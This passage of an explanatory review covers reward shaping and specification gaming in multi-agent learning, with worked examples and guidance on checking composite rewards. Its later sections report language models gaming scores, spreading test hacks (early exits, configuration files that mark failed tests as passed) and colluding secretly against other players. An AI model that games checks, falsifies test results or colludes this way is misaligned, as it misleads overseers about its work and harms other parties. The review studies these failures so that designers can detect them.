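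Those agents learned alone. For an example with teams, Pan and colleagues cite the hide-and-seek simulation of Baker and colleagues (2020), which had three to six agents. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly. Aloor and colleagues' navigating agents are a closer example of gaming a composite reward, because their loitering raised a hand-set fairness term rather than exploiting a missing penalty.

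### Shaping that cancels around a loop

The hand-over bonus invites a loop because passing the object pays and passing it back pays again. A designer can avoid this by paying for progress and charging the same amount when the agents undo it. Potential-based shaping does this with a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

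$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the same discount factor that the agent uses.

Suppose agent B stands closer to the goal than agent A, and the designer sets the potential to 0.1 when B holds the object and 0 when A holds it. The table shows one full round of the loop.

| Step | The object | Shaping reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | passes from A to B | 0.099 | 0.09900 |
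| 1 | stays with B | −0.001 | −0.00099 |
| 2 | passes back to A | −0.100 | −0.09801 |
| 3 | stays with A | 0 | 0 |

The discounted values add up to exactly zero, so the agents gain nothing by going round. The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an episode of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. That number is the same for every policy, so it can't change which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) trace some well-known faults in shaped rewards to terms that don't have this form, and show how to build potentials from distances and subgoals. With a distance-based potential, the bicycle agent would lose roughly as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

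Designers can easily forget to set the potential to zero when an episode ends. Suppose the potential is 20 just in front of the goal, and every episode stops after 100 steps without resetting it. A pair of agents that waits in front of the goal until time runs out keeps 20 × 0.99^100, or about 7.3. The agents would wait rather than finish, because the potential does drop to zero at the goal and finishing brings only 4.52.

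*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse for single agents. If an added reward isn't potential-based, it makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks, though not necessarily in all of them. For example, the hand-over bonus of 0.08 isn't potential-based, but it still leaves finishing better than looping.

### What survives with several learners

When several agents learn at once, the guarantee applies to Nash equilibria, because there is usually no single best policy to preserve. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, whether one agent receives it or all do. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, and shaping doesn't change its best response.

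In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) prove the same result with a different proof. They also prove the converse, that for shaping rewards of any other form, there may be games in which the equilibria change.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko show that for a common type of learning algorithm, adding the shaping reward is equivalent to raising the agent's initial estimate of each state's value by $\Phi$. The agent therefore takes different actions early on, which changes what the other agents experience and learn. In their experiments, this changed the joint policy the agents settled on. They also cite two earlier applications in which shaping made agents more likely to reach an equilibrium with higher rewards.

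In a social dilemma, designers usually add a cooperation term because the game's own equilibria are bad, but shaping that preserves every equilibrium also preserves the bad ones. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the game moves straight from its starting state to the end, so the shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_0)$ in all four outcomes. Defecting therefore remains the best move by the same margin.

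When reward sharing and inequity aversion work, it is because they change the equilibria. A designer who uses them therefore gives up the guarantee that the added reward leaves the equilibria unchanged, and has to check separately for loops and other faults.

Shaping is more useful in games that already have a good equilibrium. If players repeat the prisoner's dilemma and care enough about the future, they can sustain cooperation by punishing defection, but they can also settle on always defecting. A potential could steer learning toward cooperation in this game without adding a new objective. Shaping also suits coordination within a team. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested three shaping schemes in KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, encouraging players to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on particular roles.

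*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) points out that the early proofs assume a state's potential never changes. This matters when a designer adjusts terms during training. If agents enter a state when its potential is 0.1 and leave after the designer has lowered it to 0.05, the shaping rewards for entering and leaving no longer cancel, and the agents keep the difference.

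Some rewards change the agents' objective even though they sum to zero around a loop. One is the reward described earlier for each change in welfare, calculated from the agents' running totals. It changes the objective, as intended, because the designer doesn't reset the final welfare to zero. But if rewards aren't discounted, the agents can't collect the same gain twice by undoing and repeating it.

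### Larger models and faulty rewards

A hackable reward does no harm until an agent finds a policy that exploits it, so the agent's abilities matter. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 with the nine faulty rewards described at the start. For each reward, they trained neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, and compared the proxy with the true reward.

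In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. At that point the network's behaviour shifted and the proxy reward rose. These changes were hard to predict from results with smaller networks.

The clearest case is a simulated motorway where cars merge from a slip road. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded average speed. With smaller neural networks, the automated cars merged and slowed the other traffic slightly. With larger ones, they stopped on the slip road so that the main traffic never had to slow down.

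If ten cars all travel at 25 metres per second after a merge, their average speed is 25. If one car stops and the other nine travel at 30, the average rises to 27, even though the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. A single policy controls all the automated cars, so one learner is gaming the average, without any conflict between agents.

In an epidemic simulation, Pan and colleagues left political cost out of a reward that covered public health and the economy. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before hospitals showed clear signs of infection. That kept both illness and average restrictions low, but the policy would have been politically costly. This fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, because the agent improved the two rewarded goals and worsened the omitted one.

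An agent's ability depended on its control and information as well as its network size. When the agent in a traffic simulation could control acceleration more finely, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. When more testing for infections gave the epidemic agent better information, the true reward also fell slightly.

Greater ability doesn't always lower the true reward. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

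Most of the nine proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, but gaming still occurred. A correlation describes only the policies sampled, and training selects for unusual policies with very high proxy scores. So even if a fairness term tracks real fairness in ordinary runs, a designer can't assume it will still do so after optimisation.

### Reasoning models in 2026

The networks in that study were small and learned one task each. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models in eight settings where an unintended action scores well. In one, a model has to log confirmed sales but can reach its quota only by recording an invalid one. In another, it has to complete a list of tasks, one of which is an empty file, and it has information that the automatic check covers only the format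 of the answers.

Every frontier model tested gamed the score in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

To find out what drives this, they compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training, mainly reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of gaming rose by 32% in the pair whose first model had already learned from examples of reasoning, and by 56% to 170% in the other three. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. One possible reason for this difference is that these models had trained on many coding problems and may have learned similar tricks there.

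Part of the rise may reflect greater ability rather than a stronger tendency to game the reward. Some earlier models made too little progress in the harder settings to have a chance to exploit them, so they look honest on this measure.

Comparing the same model at different levels of reasoning avoids some of this problem, and the effect in that comparison was weaker. All six models gamed more with high reasoning effort than with low, but in three cases the error bars overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to less gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Letting a model abandon the task, or telling it not to exploit the flaw, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

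Pan and colleagues trained agents on the faulty reward itself, so the reward shaped their behaviour directly. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models that were given a faulty score only after training and could read about how it worked. This second setup is closer to a simulation in which a language model sees a composite score and proposes rules to raise it, as in Kumar and colleagues' search.

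Both studies suggest that a composite reward that looked safe with weaker agents should be tested again with stronger ones. But neither study included several learners or tested a reward for cooperation or fairness. Applying the finding to hand-designed social rewards is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, since agents in a group can also raise a score in ways that depend on what the others learn.

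## What do other learning agents add to the problem?

When one agent learns alone, the reward for each of its policies stays fixed during training. When several agents learn at once, the reward for a policy also depends on the other agents' behavior, which keeps changing. A composite reward can therefore work in every test with a single learner but fail when all the agents learn.

The prisoner's dilemma with inequity aversion shows how. With both penalties at 0.5, as in the earlier table, cooperating is the better move against a cooperator (3 to 2.5) and defecting is better against a defector (1 to −2.5). A designer who trains one agent against a partner that always cooperates will therefore see it learn to cooperate. But if the partner cooperates with probability $p$, cooperating is better only when

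$$3p - 2.5(1-p) > 2.5p + (1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{7}{8}.$$

Two untrained agents that act at random cooperate half the time. Each averages 0.25 when it cooperates and 1.75 when it defects, so both learn to defect. The more often one defects, the more reason the other has to defect too. They end up with 1 each, although the same reward would give them 3 each if both cooperated.

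Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria of this game. Which one the agents reach depends on where they start, how they learn, and the weights. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection. With no penalty for being behind and a penalty of 1 for being ahead, the threshold falls from 7/8 to 1/4, and the same random agents learn to cooperate. Cooperation is an equilibrium under both sets of weights, so a designer who checks only for that can't tell which set leads these agents to cooperate.

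### Failures that agents cause each other

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) sorts the failures that agents cause each other into five classes. It offers toy models and examples from other work, but no new experiments. For each class, the table adds an example involving a social reward and the kind of evidence for it.

| Class | What happens | Example with a social reward | Evidence |
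|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system past a limit that at least one of them didn't anticipate | Each agent picks a little more, and the apples run out | Trained agents |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are compatible | All agents defect, although all prefer cooperation | Trained agents |
| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits the gaps in another's model | An agent times its income to lower its tax | Trained agents |
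| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false evidence or hides true evidence | An agent that cheats on tests gets more work | Language-model agents, for false evidence only |
| Goal co-option | One agent changes the system that another runs on | An agent rewrites another's reward | Attacks on classifiers, but none in these simulations |

Manheim models accidental steering with a threshold. Each agent's own measure is the amount it takes, $x_i$. The shared goal is $a + \sum x_i$ while the total taken is at or below a limit $T$, and $a - \sum x_i$ above it. Suppose $a$ is 50, $T$ is 20 and five agents take 4 each, so the shared goal is 70. If one agent takes 5 instead, its own measure rises by 1 and the shared goal falls to 29. An agent that sees only its own amount cannot tell that the group has crossed the limit.

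As the agents in the commons game got better at picking apples, the game collapsed in much the same way. Those agents were also selfish, so ignorance was only part of the cause. The agents don't have to be sophisticated. Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was listed at tens of millions of dollars.

In a coordination failure, every agent would prefer a different outcome, but no agent can reach it alone. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse groups that stopped eating in Cleanup are one example. Even a fully shared goal doesn't guarantee coordination. Xu and colleagues' agents all trained on the group's total and still collected far fewer apples than were available.

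### Timing income to lower tax

The simulated economy of Zheng and colleagues is the clearest example of adversarial optimisation against a fairness score. Its planner sets income tax to maximise equality multiplied by productivity. Each episode has ten tax periods. The planner announces a tax schedule at the start of each period, then collects the tax at the end and divides it equally among the four agents.

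The agents learned to alternate between high-income and low-income periods, which lowered their average tax rate. Suppose a schedule takes 40% of the first 100 coins an agent earns in a period and 20% of anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in total. If it earns nothing in the first period and 200 in the second, it pays 60, because half of its income is taxed at the lower rate. If the two rates were reversed, alternating would raise its tax from 40 coins to 60.

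The 20 coins that the agent saves would have gone into the common pot and been split equally among the four agents, so the agent gains 15 overall and the other three lose 5 each. Zheng and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with the highest-skilled agent, the kind that a tax meant to increase equality should take the most from. They plot the tax it actually paid in one example episode beside the larger amount it would have owed on a steady income, but don't give the difference as a number, so the loss to the planner's objective is unknown.

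The agents did the same under the Saez formula, a standard economic method for setting tax rates, so a learned planner isn't the cause. Zheng and colleagues attribute the behaviour to tax rates that fall at high incomes. That explanation fits only part of the learned schedule, which lowered the rate on incomes between about 160 and 510 coins but raised it above 510.

The planner still did well, with equality multiplied by productivity 16% higher than under the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, equality was 47% higher and productivity 11% lower. These results already include the effects of tax gaming, because the agents were still adapting while the planner learned. The gaming did not falsify the planner's score, because its equality measure uses the coins that agents actually hold at the end.

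Learning on two levels also makes training unstable. When the planner changes the tax, the agents' rewards change, and the agents' response then changes the planner's reward. Zheng and colleagues argue that training a planner on agents with fixed policies would achieve little, because its score would not reflect how people respond to tax. They first trained the agents without taxes, then introduced taxes under a cap that rose gradually from 10% to 100%.

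The result can also weaken when the population changes. When Zheng and colleagues tested a tax schedule from the simulation on paid human participants, it only matched the Saez formula on equality multiplied by productivity. Some participants blocked others from reaching resources or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents hadn't done. The human version had no trading and accounted for labour differently, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows that a planner can face strategies that were absent from its training.

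### Arms races that uncover loopholes

Competition can give agents a reason to use a loophole that they had no reason to use before. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. After a preparation phase, the hiders got 1 at each step if no seeker could see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers got the opposite, and neither team was rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

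After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million to learn to use ramps to climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. Baker and colleagues expected ramp locking to be the last stage, but after a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

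The ride exploits a quirk in the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when its feet are off the ground. If the agent holds the box underneath it, the box moves too. The quirk existed from the first episode, but seekers had no reason to ride a box until the hiders locked the ramps, because before then they could carry a ramp to the shelter. Box riding emerged about 270 million episodes after the ramp defence, so a designer who had stopped watching when that defence appeared would have missed it.

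The hiders also found loopholes. Some ran out of the play area while using boxes as shields, which kept them hidden without the building that the game was meant to encourage. The rules discourage this with a penalty of 10 for going too far outside an 18-metre square, compared with a reward of at most 1 for each step spent hidden.

Manheim's adversarial class covers only part of this. The seekers exploited a weakness in the hiders' defence, but running out of the play area is ordinary specification gaming that competition made worthwhile. The hide-and-seek reward has no cooperation or fairness term. Competing for apples could similarly lead agents to exploit the terms of a composite reward, but this is an inference from a game with a much simpler reward.

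The reward was a poor measure of these changes because one team's gain is the other's loss, so the rewards stay the same if both improve equally. Baker and colleagues tracked the arms race by measuring how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked.

### Changing who is counted

A measure that averages over agents can improve when an agent is removed. Suppose three agents have returns of 10, 10 and 1, giving a mean of 7 and an equality measure of 0.71. Removing the poorest agent from the calculation raises the mean to 10 and equality to 1, although no agent's return has increased. The table compares this with counting the removed agent's return as zero. The generalised Gini function again uses halving weights, starting at 1/2 for the poorest agent.

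| Measure | All three agents | Poorest agent left out | Removed agent counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| Mean | 7 | 10 | 6.67 |
| Equality measure | 0.71 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Worst-off return | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Generalised Gini | 4.25 | 7.50 | 3.75 |
| Product | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Leaving out the poorest agent improves four of the six measures, including the worst-off agent's return, which is supposed to protect the poorest. The effect on the product depends on the unit of reward. Here the product stays the same only because the missing return is exactly 1. If the designer counted tenths of an apple, the returns would be 100, 100 and 10, and removing the poorest agent would divide the product by 10.

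A weighted sum can reward removing the poorest agent even without a large fairness weight. If the score is the total plus $w$ times the equality measure, leaving that agent out lowers the total by 1 apple and adds $0.286w$, so the score rises whenever $w$ is above 3.5. In the earlier four-agent example, an even outcome scored higher than an uneven one only when the weight was above 21.3.

Removing a poor agent to raise a fairness score is closest to input filtering among Manheim's classes, because the evidence that remains is true but selective. This is possible only if the game lets agents remove each other. In Akkil and colleagues' simulated town, agents could remove each other by vote, and in the commons game they could tag a rival out of play for 25 steps. There seems to be no documented case of agents learning to do this to raise a fairness score, so the possibility remains hypothetical.

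A simulation can have the same fault without any gaming. In Niranjani and colleagues' public goods game, the overseer keeps eliminating the poorest agent. They avoid the fault by averaging wealth over all six agents, dead or alive. If they had counted only the survivors, productivity under full contributions would have been about 1 instead of 0.75, and the increase would have come from eliminating the poor agents.

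Researchers can also introduce the problem when they clean their data. In the human tax experiments, Zheng and colleagues dropped 14 of 125 episodes because total productivity was below 1,000 coins. They did this because some participants had lost their connection or hadn't moved. But productivity is half of the score they were testing, so the filter would also hide it if a tax discouraged people from working.

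### Exploits that spread

Once one agent has found an exploit, others may pick it up without discovering it themselves. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using language models that write programs. They first trained small models on documents about how the testing software works, then rewarded them for passing its tests. The models learned to cheat, some by making the program exit with a success signal before the tests could record a failure, and others by adding a configuration file that reported failed tests as passed.

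Hu and colleagues then gave other models a few of these passing programs as references for a new task. They counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known cheating method, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter evaluation. The table gives the share of submissions that were hacks when a model saw five references.

| Model that saw the references | Configuration-file exploit | Early-exit exploit |
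|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file spread more easily because it looks like useful testing equipment, while an early exit has no obvious connection to the task. A low rate of exploit use can mean that a model is unwilling to use the exploit or unable to. The rate can also rise under pressure. With three references, GPT-5.5 used the configuration-file exploit in 0.8% of first submissions. When it could revise programs that had failed, it cheated in 14.5% of those cases, though this figure varied widely between runs.

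The exploit also spread through written plans. Models that had learned to cheat as programmers proposed cheating when asked to plan, and other models carried out the plans. When both the planner and the programmer received feedback, Llama 3.3 70B used the exploit on 40.9% of tasks, although it hadn't copied it from code.

Whether an exploit dies out depends partly on how many honest solutions circulate alongside it. Suppose each agent sees $k$ passing programs from the previous agent, and a small fraction $x$ of them are hacks. The chance of seeing one hack is about $kx$. If an agent that sees one hack copies it with probability $\theta_1$, new hacks appear at a rate of about $k\theta_1 x$ per attempt. Honest passing programs appear at rate $u_0$. The fraction of hacks among passing programs is therefore multiplied at each step by

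$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{k\theta_1}{u_0}.$$

With five references and a copying probability of 0.1, $\mathcal{R}$ is 0.63 on easy tasks that agents solve honestly 80% of the time, so the exploit fades. On hard tasks that they solve honestly 30% of the time, $\mathcal{R}$ is 1.67, and the exploit spreads. The formula holds only while hacks are rare, and it assumes that agents cheat only after seeing an example.

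Across the full set of tasks in the experiments, hacks usually became rarer as programs passed along a chain of agents. But on hard tasks, hacks persisted in several chains after the original cheating model had left. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit exploit became more common along the chain, and comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive.

A cheating agent can also gain influence without being copied. When language models assigned tasks to four programmers based on their past work and test results, several chose the cheating programmer more often than an honest version of the same model. This fits Manheim's spoofing class because false test results misled the model assigning the work, whether or not any agent intended to deceive it.

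The models that copied the exploits received no further training, so they adapted only to the text they were given. Trained policies can share an exploit more directly. Baker and colleagues' agents all used the same network parameters, so anything one agent learned was immediately available to the others. In Kumar and colleagues' simulation, all six agents follow the same written rules, so an exploit in those rules would reach them all at once. However, Hu and colleagues studied software tests, and nobody has shown an exploit of a cooperation or fairness score spreading in the same way.

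### Trading favours

A cooperation term can encourage several agents to manipulate the system together, a kind of scheme that Manheim's list leaves out. Suppose a designer gives an agent a bonus $b$ each time it gives an apple to another. The giver loses 1 apple and gains $b$, so if $b$ is below 1, it ends up worse off when its partner never gives back. A designer who tests the bonus on one learner with a selfish partner will find nothing wrong.

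Two learners can instead give each other an apple at every step. Neither gains or loses any apples, and both collect $b$ each time. An agent that keeps its partner's apple gains 1 at that step. If the partner responds by never giving again, the cheat loses the bonus from then on. With discount factor $\gamma$, trading is worth $b/(1-\gamma)$, so it is stable as long as

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma} \ge 1, \qquad \text{that is, } b \ge 1-\gamma .$$

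With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 is enough to sustain the trade. At a bonus of 0.1, two agents that trade for 1,000 steps collect 100 each and record 2,000 acts of generosity, while the group has no more apples than before. Unlike the hand-over loop in the previous section, which was profitable for a team with one shared reward, this loop needs each agent to rely on the other. The same threat that sustains real cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma sustains it. Never giving is also an equilibrium, so some training runs might exploit the bonus while others ignore it.

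There is little direct evidence that agents learn this exploit. The closest evidence comes from language-model agents that formed secret alliances. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games a private message channel or a private strategic hint to share with one partner. They told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players, and it became active only if both partners agreed.

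Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted an offer that left out the unfairness and the adversarial language. Zeng and Rudzicz then let four small models play with the tools. In a bluffing game, agents with the private channel cut their rate of challenging other players from 97.6% to 30.7%, and about three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. A peace measure that counted challenges would have improved because of a pact against the other players.

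In a text version of Cleanup, the equality measure over 20 games was 0.937 without secret tools, 0.670 with the private channel and 0.786 with the hint. Timing could explain most of the gap between the two tools, because agents received the channel at game 5 and the hint at game 10. If the outsiders earned nothing after the alliance formed and its members kept earning at the same rate, equality would be about 0.70 with the channel and 0.83 with the hint. The outsiders also almost stopped cleaning and firing at others. If the equality measure had counted only the two allies, whose scores were similar, it would have been close to 1.

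The experimenters supplied the secret tools, and neither game gave a bonus for cooperation. The results show that language-model agents will help a partner to the disadvantage of others when given the tools to do so. The experiments did not test whether agents would discover such a scheme themselves to get a cooperation bonus.

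## How can a designer check the behaviour and repair the reward?

A composite reward can stay high while agents trade favours or leave one of them with nothing, so a designer needs evidence other than the reward. Before checking the agents, the designer needs to check that the game poses a social dilemma, because otherwise the agents have no dilemma to solve.

### Does the game pose a dilemma?

A Schelling diagram plots the return one agent gets from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other agents that cooperate. In a group with $k$ cooperators, $R_c(k)$ and $R_d(k)$ are the average returns of cooperators and defectors. If $\ell$ of the other agents cooperate, the remaining agent gets $R_c(\ell+1)$ by cooperating and $R_d(\ell)$ by defecting. Hughes and colleagues drew these two curves to confirm that Cleanup and Harvest are social dilemmas. They say a game has the greed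 property if defecting gives a higher return than cooperating when many others cooperate, and the fear property if it does so when few others cooperate.

In the public goods game described earlier, with six agents and a multiplier of $m$, an agent gets $10m(\ell+1)/6$ if it contributes its 10 tokens and $10 + 10m\ell/6$ if it keeps them. The table shows the two ends of each payoff curve.

| Multiplier $m$ | Contributes alone | Keeps, nobody contributes | Contributes, all others do | Keeps, all others contribute |
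|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 10 | 7.5 | 16.25 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 15 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 13.3 | 10 | 80 | 76.7 |

With a multiplier of 1.5, fear and greed both give agents a reason to keep their tokens, but each agent gets 15 if all contribute and 10 if nobody does, so the game is a dilemma. At 0.75, keeping the tokens is best for both the agent and the group. At 8, a selfish agent contributes anyway. A cooperation score that counted contributions would rise with them in all three games, but only the rise at 1.5 would mean that agents had overcome a temptation.

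A designer can redraw the diagram with the trained reward to see which problem remains after the extra terms are added. In the prisoner's dilemma, reward sharing with a weight of 0.5 removes fear but not greed, so one agent can still profit by exploiting the other. Inequity aversion with both penalties at 0.5 removes greed, but fear remains and mutual defection persists. Raising the reward-sharing weight to 0.7 removes both fear and greed.

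In a Markov game, the curves depend on which policies the designer counts as cooperative. Hughes and colleagues produced theirs by changing the rules for some agents, and a group that took turns cleaning might give different curves. The curves are also averages, so they don't show whether some cooperators do far more work than others.

The diagram also assumes that each agent decides for itself. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), a language model writes one program that controls all ten agents in Cleanup, so no agent can choose to defect. Gallego acknowledges that this turns the dilemma into a scheduling problem. The study can show whether a search finds a fair division of labour, but not whether self-interested agents would stick to it.

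### Checking the trained agents

The designer should report each reward term separately from the sum, along with the poorest agent's return. Gallego's study shows why. In it, a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly rewrote the prompts, helper functions and feedback given to the model that writes the program, and kept the changes that raised one chosen objective. The table gives averages from Cleanup, with two runs for each optimised row.

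| Model writing the program | Objective | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | None (original set-up) | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None (original set-up) | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
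| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off return | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

An efficiency of 3.20 means that the ten agents earned 320 each on average, but the worst-off agent lost 211. Equality can be just as misleading on its own. When a smaller model, Gemma 4 26B, wrote the program with the original set-up, the agents never picked apples and kept firing the cleaning beam, which reduced their reward by 1 per shot. Every agent lost 1,000, so the group got a perfect equality score.

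Reporting each term separately can't reveal a quality that none of the terms measures, so the designer also needs a measure that the agents weren't optimised on and that isn't closely related to the objective. If a search maximises the worst-off return, high equality adds little evidence, because both measures rise when the poorest agent gains. A count of who cleaned is better evidence, but it stops being independent if the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the count looks right.

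When the policy is a program, the designer can also read it. In Gallego's efficiency runs, the programs assigned cleaning to the same agents throughout. In three of the four runs that maximised the worst-off agent's return, the coding agent wrote a cleaning rotation into the instructions. In one resulting program, two agents clean at a time and the cleaners change every 50 steps. In the fourth run, all the agents switched between cleaning and picking at the same time. The instructions given to the coding agent didn't mention rotation.

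To find out what a term does, the designer can remove it and train again. If the behaviour the term is named for disappears, the term was probably producing it. If nothing changes, the term may be useless, or another term may be having the same effect. Suppose an attack on a rival adds 0.10 to a score through productivity but subtracts 0.20 through a conflict term and 0.15 through a survival term. An attack then lowers the score by 0.25 with both terms in place, by 0.05 without the conflict term, and by 0.10 without the survival term. Removing one term at a time would suggest that neither matters, but an attack raises the score if both are gone. The designer therefore needs to remove overlapping terms together as well as separately. Removing a term can also change the overall size of the reward, which affected learning in Mohamed and colleagues' control.

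A designer can test whether more optimisation breaks the link between the reward and the true objective by training stronger agents, using larger networks, longer training or a better search. Gallego's coding agent provides such a test. When it optimised for efficiency, the group's total rose sharply with both models, but the worst-off agent lost more than before. Exactly how much more is uncertain because there were so few runs. Equality still rose, because the total grew faster than the gaps between agents. Training stronger agents can confirm a fault but can't rule one out, since an even stronger agent might still find one, as the late discovery of box riding in the hide-and-seek game showed.

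A designer can also change the incentives, such as by making agents give up more reward to clean or by making the common pool less productive. Running the finished policies under the new incentives tests whether the agents respond to the situation or repeat a habit, like the groups whose evolved rules kept them contributing to a losing pool. Training new agents under the new incentives tests whether the reward still produces the intended behaviour. Finished policies may fail the first test because they can't observe the change, which isn't necessarily a fault in the reward.

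### Unfamiliar partners and rules

Agents that train together can cooperate in ways that work only with each other. Suppose two agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each earns 30 if both always cooperate, or if both start by cooperating and then copy the other's last move. No test within the original group would separate these two policies, but they produce different results against a partner that always defects. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 while the partner earns 50, and an agent that copies earns 9 while the partner earns 14.

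Leibo and colleagues released Melting Pot in 2021 for tests of this kind. It is a suite of multi-agent games, including versions of Cleanup and Harvest, in which trained agents play with partners they didn't train with.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds unfamiliar rules to the same two games. In its version of Cleanup, agents have to work out which tools remove which kinds of waste. They pick up two tools in order, and only 7 of the 16 possible pairs do anything. The pairs' effects differ between episodes, which gives about 58 million possible sets of rules. In its version of Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness affect both its reward and how fast it grows back. Five agents play each set of rules for five trials of up to 400 steps. They can keep notes between trials but can't talk to each other.

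Guo and colleagues tested eight language models in teams of five copies. Claude Opus 5.5 earned the most in both games. In the Cleanup version, almost every model earned more in the second trial than in the first, but the cleaning became concentrated among fewer agents. A designer who looked only at returns would have seen the improvement and missed this change. In the Harvest version, every team eventually used up the apples, even though the strongest model explicitly discussed the dilemma in its notes.

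They then formed a team from five different models. In Cleanup, one cooperative agent kept the river clean enough for everyone, but this lowered its own return. In Harvest, one cooperative agent could not save the apples. This is probably because one agent can do a large share of a group's cleaning, while the others can pick any apples it leaves on the tree.

These results come from three sampled sets of rules per model and did not involve a composite reward. They show what the check can detect, not how agents trained for cooperation or fairness would perform. An agent may also do poorly with strangers because the reward taught it to exploit others, or because it can't predict what its new partners will do.

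### Showing the measures to the optimiser

Separate measures may also help the optimiser. In Gallego's earlier study, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for Cleanup with and without seeing four outcome measures alongside the reward. With the measures, efficiency rose from 1.79 to 2.75 and equality from 0.13 to 0.54. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, efficiency rose from 1.14 to 1.37 and equality from −0.47 to 0.09. In Gathering, a game with no cleaning, Gemini's results were almost identical with and without the measures.

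Gallego's explanation for the gain is that too little and too much cleaning can earn the same reward. For example, suppose each agent that cleans loses 50 over an episode. In one group, two agents clean and the other eight pick only 50 apples each, because waste has slowed the growth. In another, six agents clean and the other four pick 150 each. If each apple is worth 1, both groups earn 300 in total.

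| Group | Total return | Average return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cleaners, 8 pickers | 300 | 30 | 0.47 |
| 6 cleaners, 4 pickers | 300 | 30 | −0.60 |

A model given only the average of 30 has no basis for choosing between adding cleaners and removing them, but the equality scores distinguish the two groups. The programs are consistent with this explanation. One produced with the extra measures sent more agents to clean as waste increased, while another produced with the reward alone allowed only four particular agents to clean.

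The explanation is still untested, because Gallego didn't show the model one measure at a time. The prompt with the measures also defined each one in words, and the model may have got ideas from those definitions that it wouldn't have got from the numbers alone.

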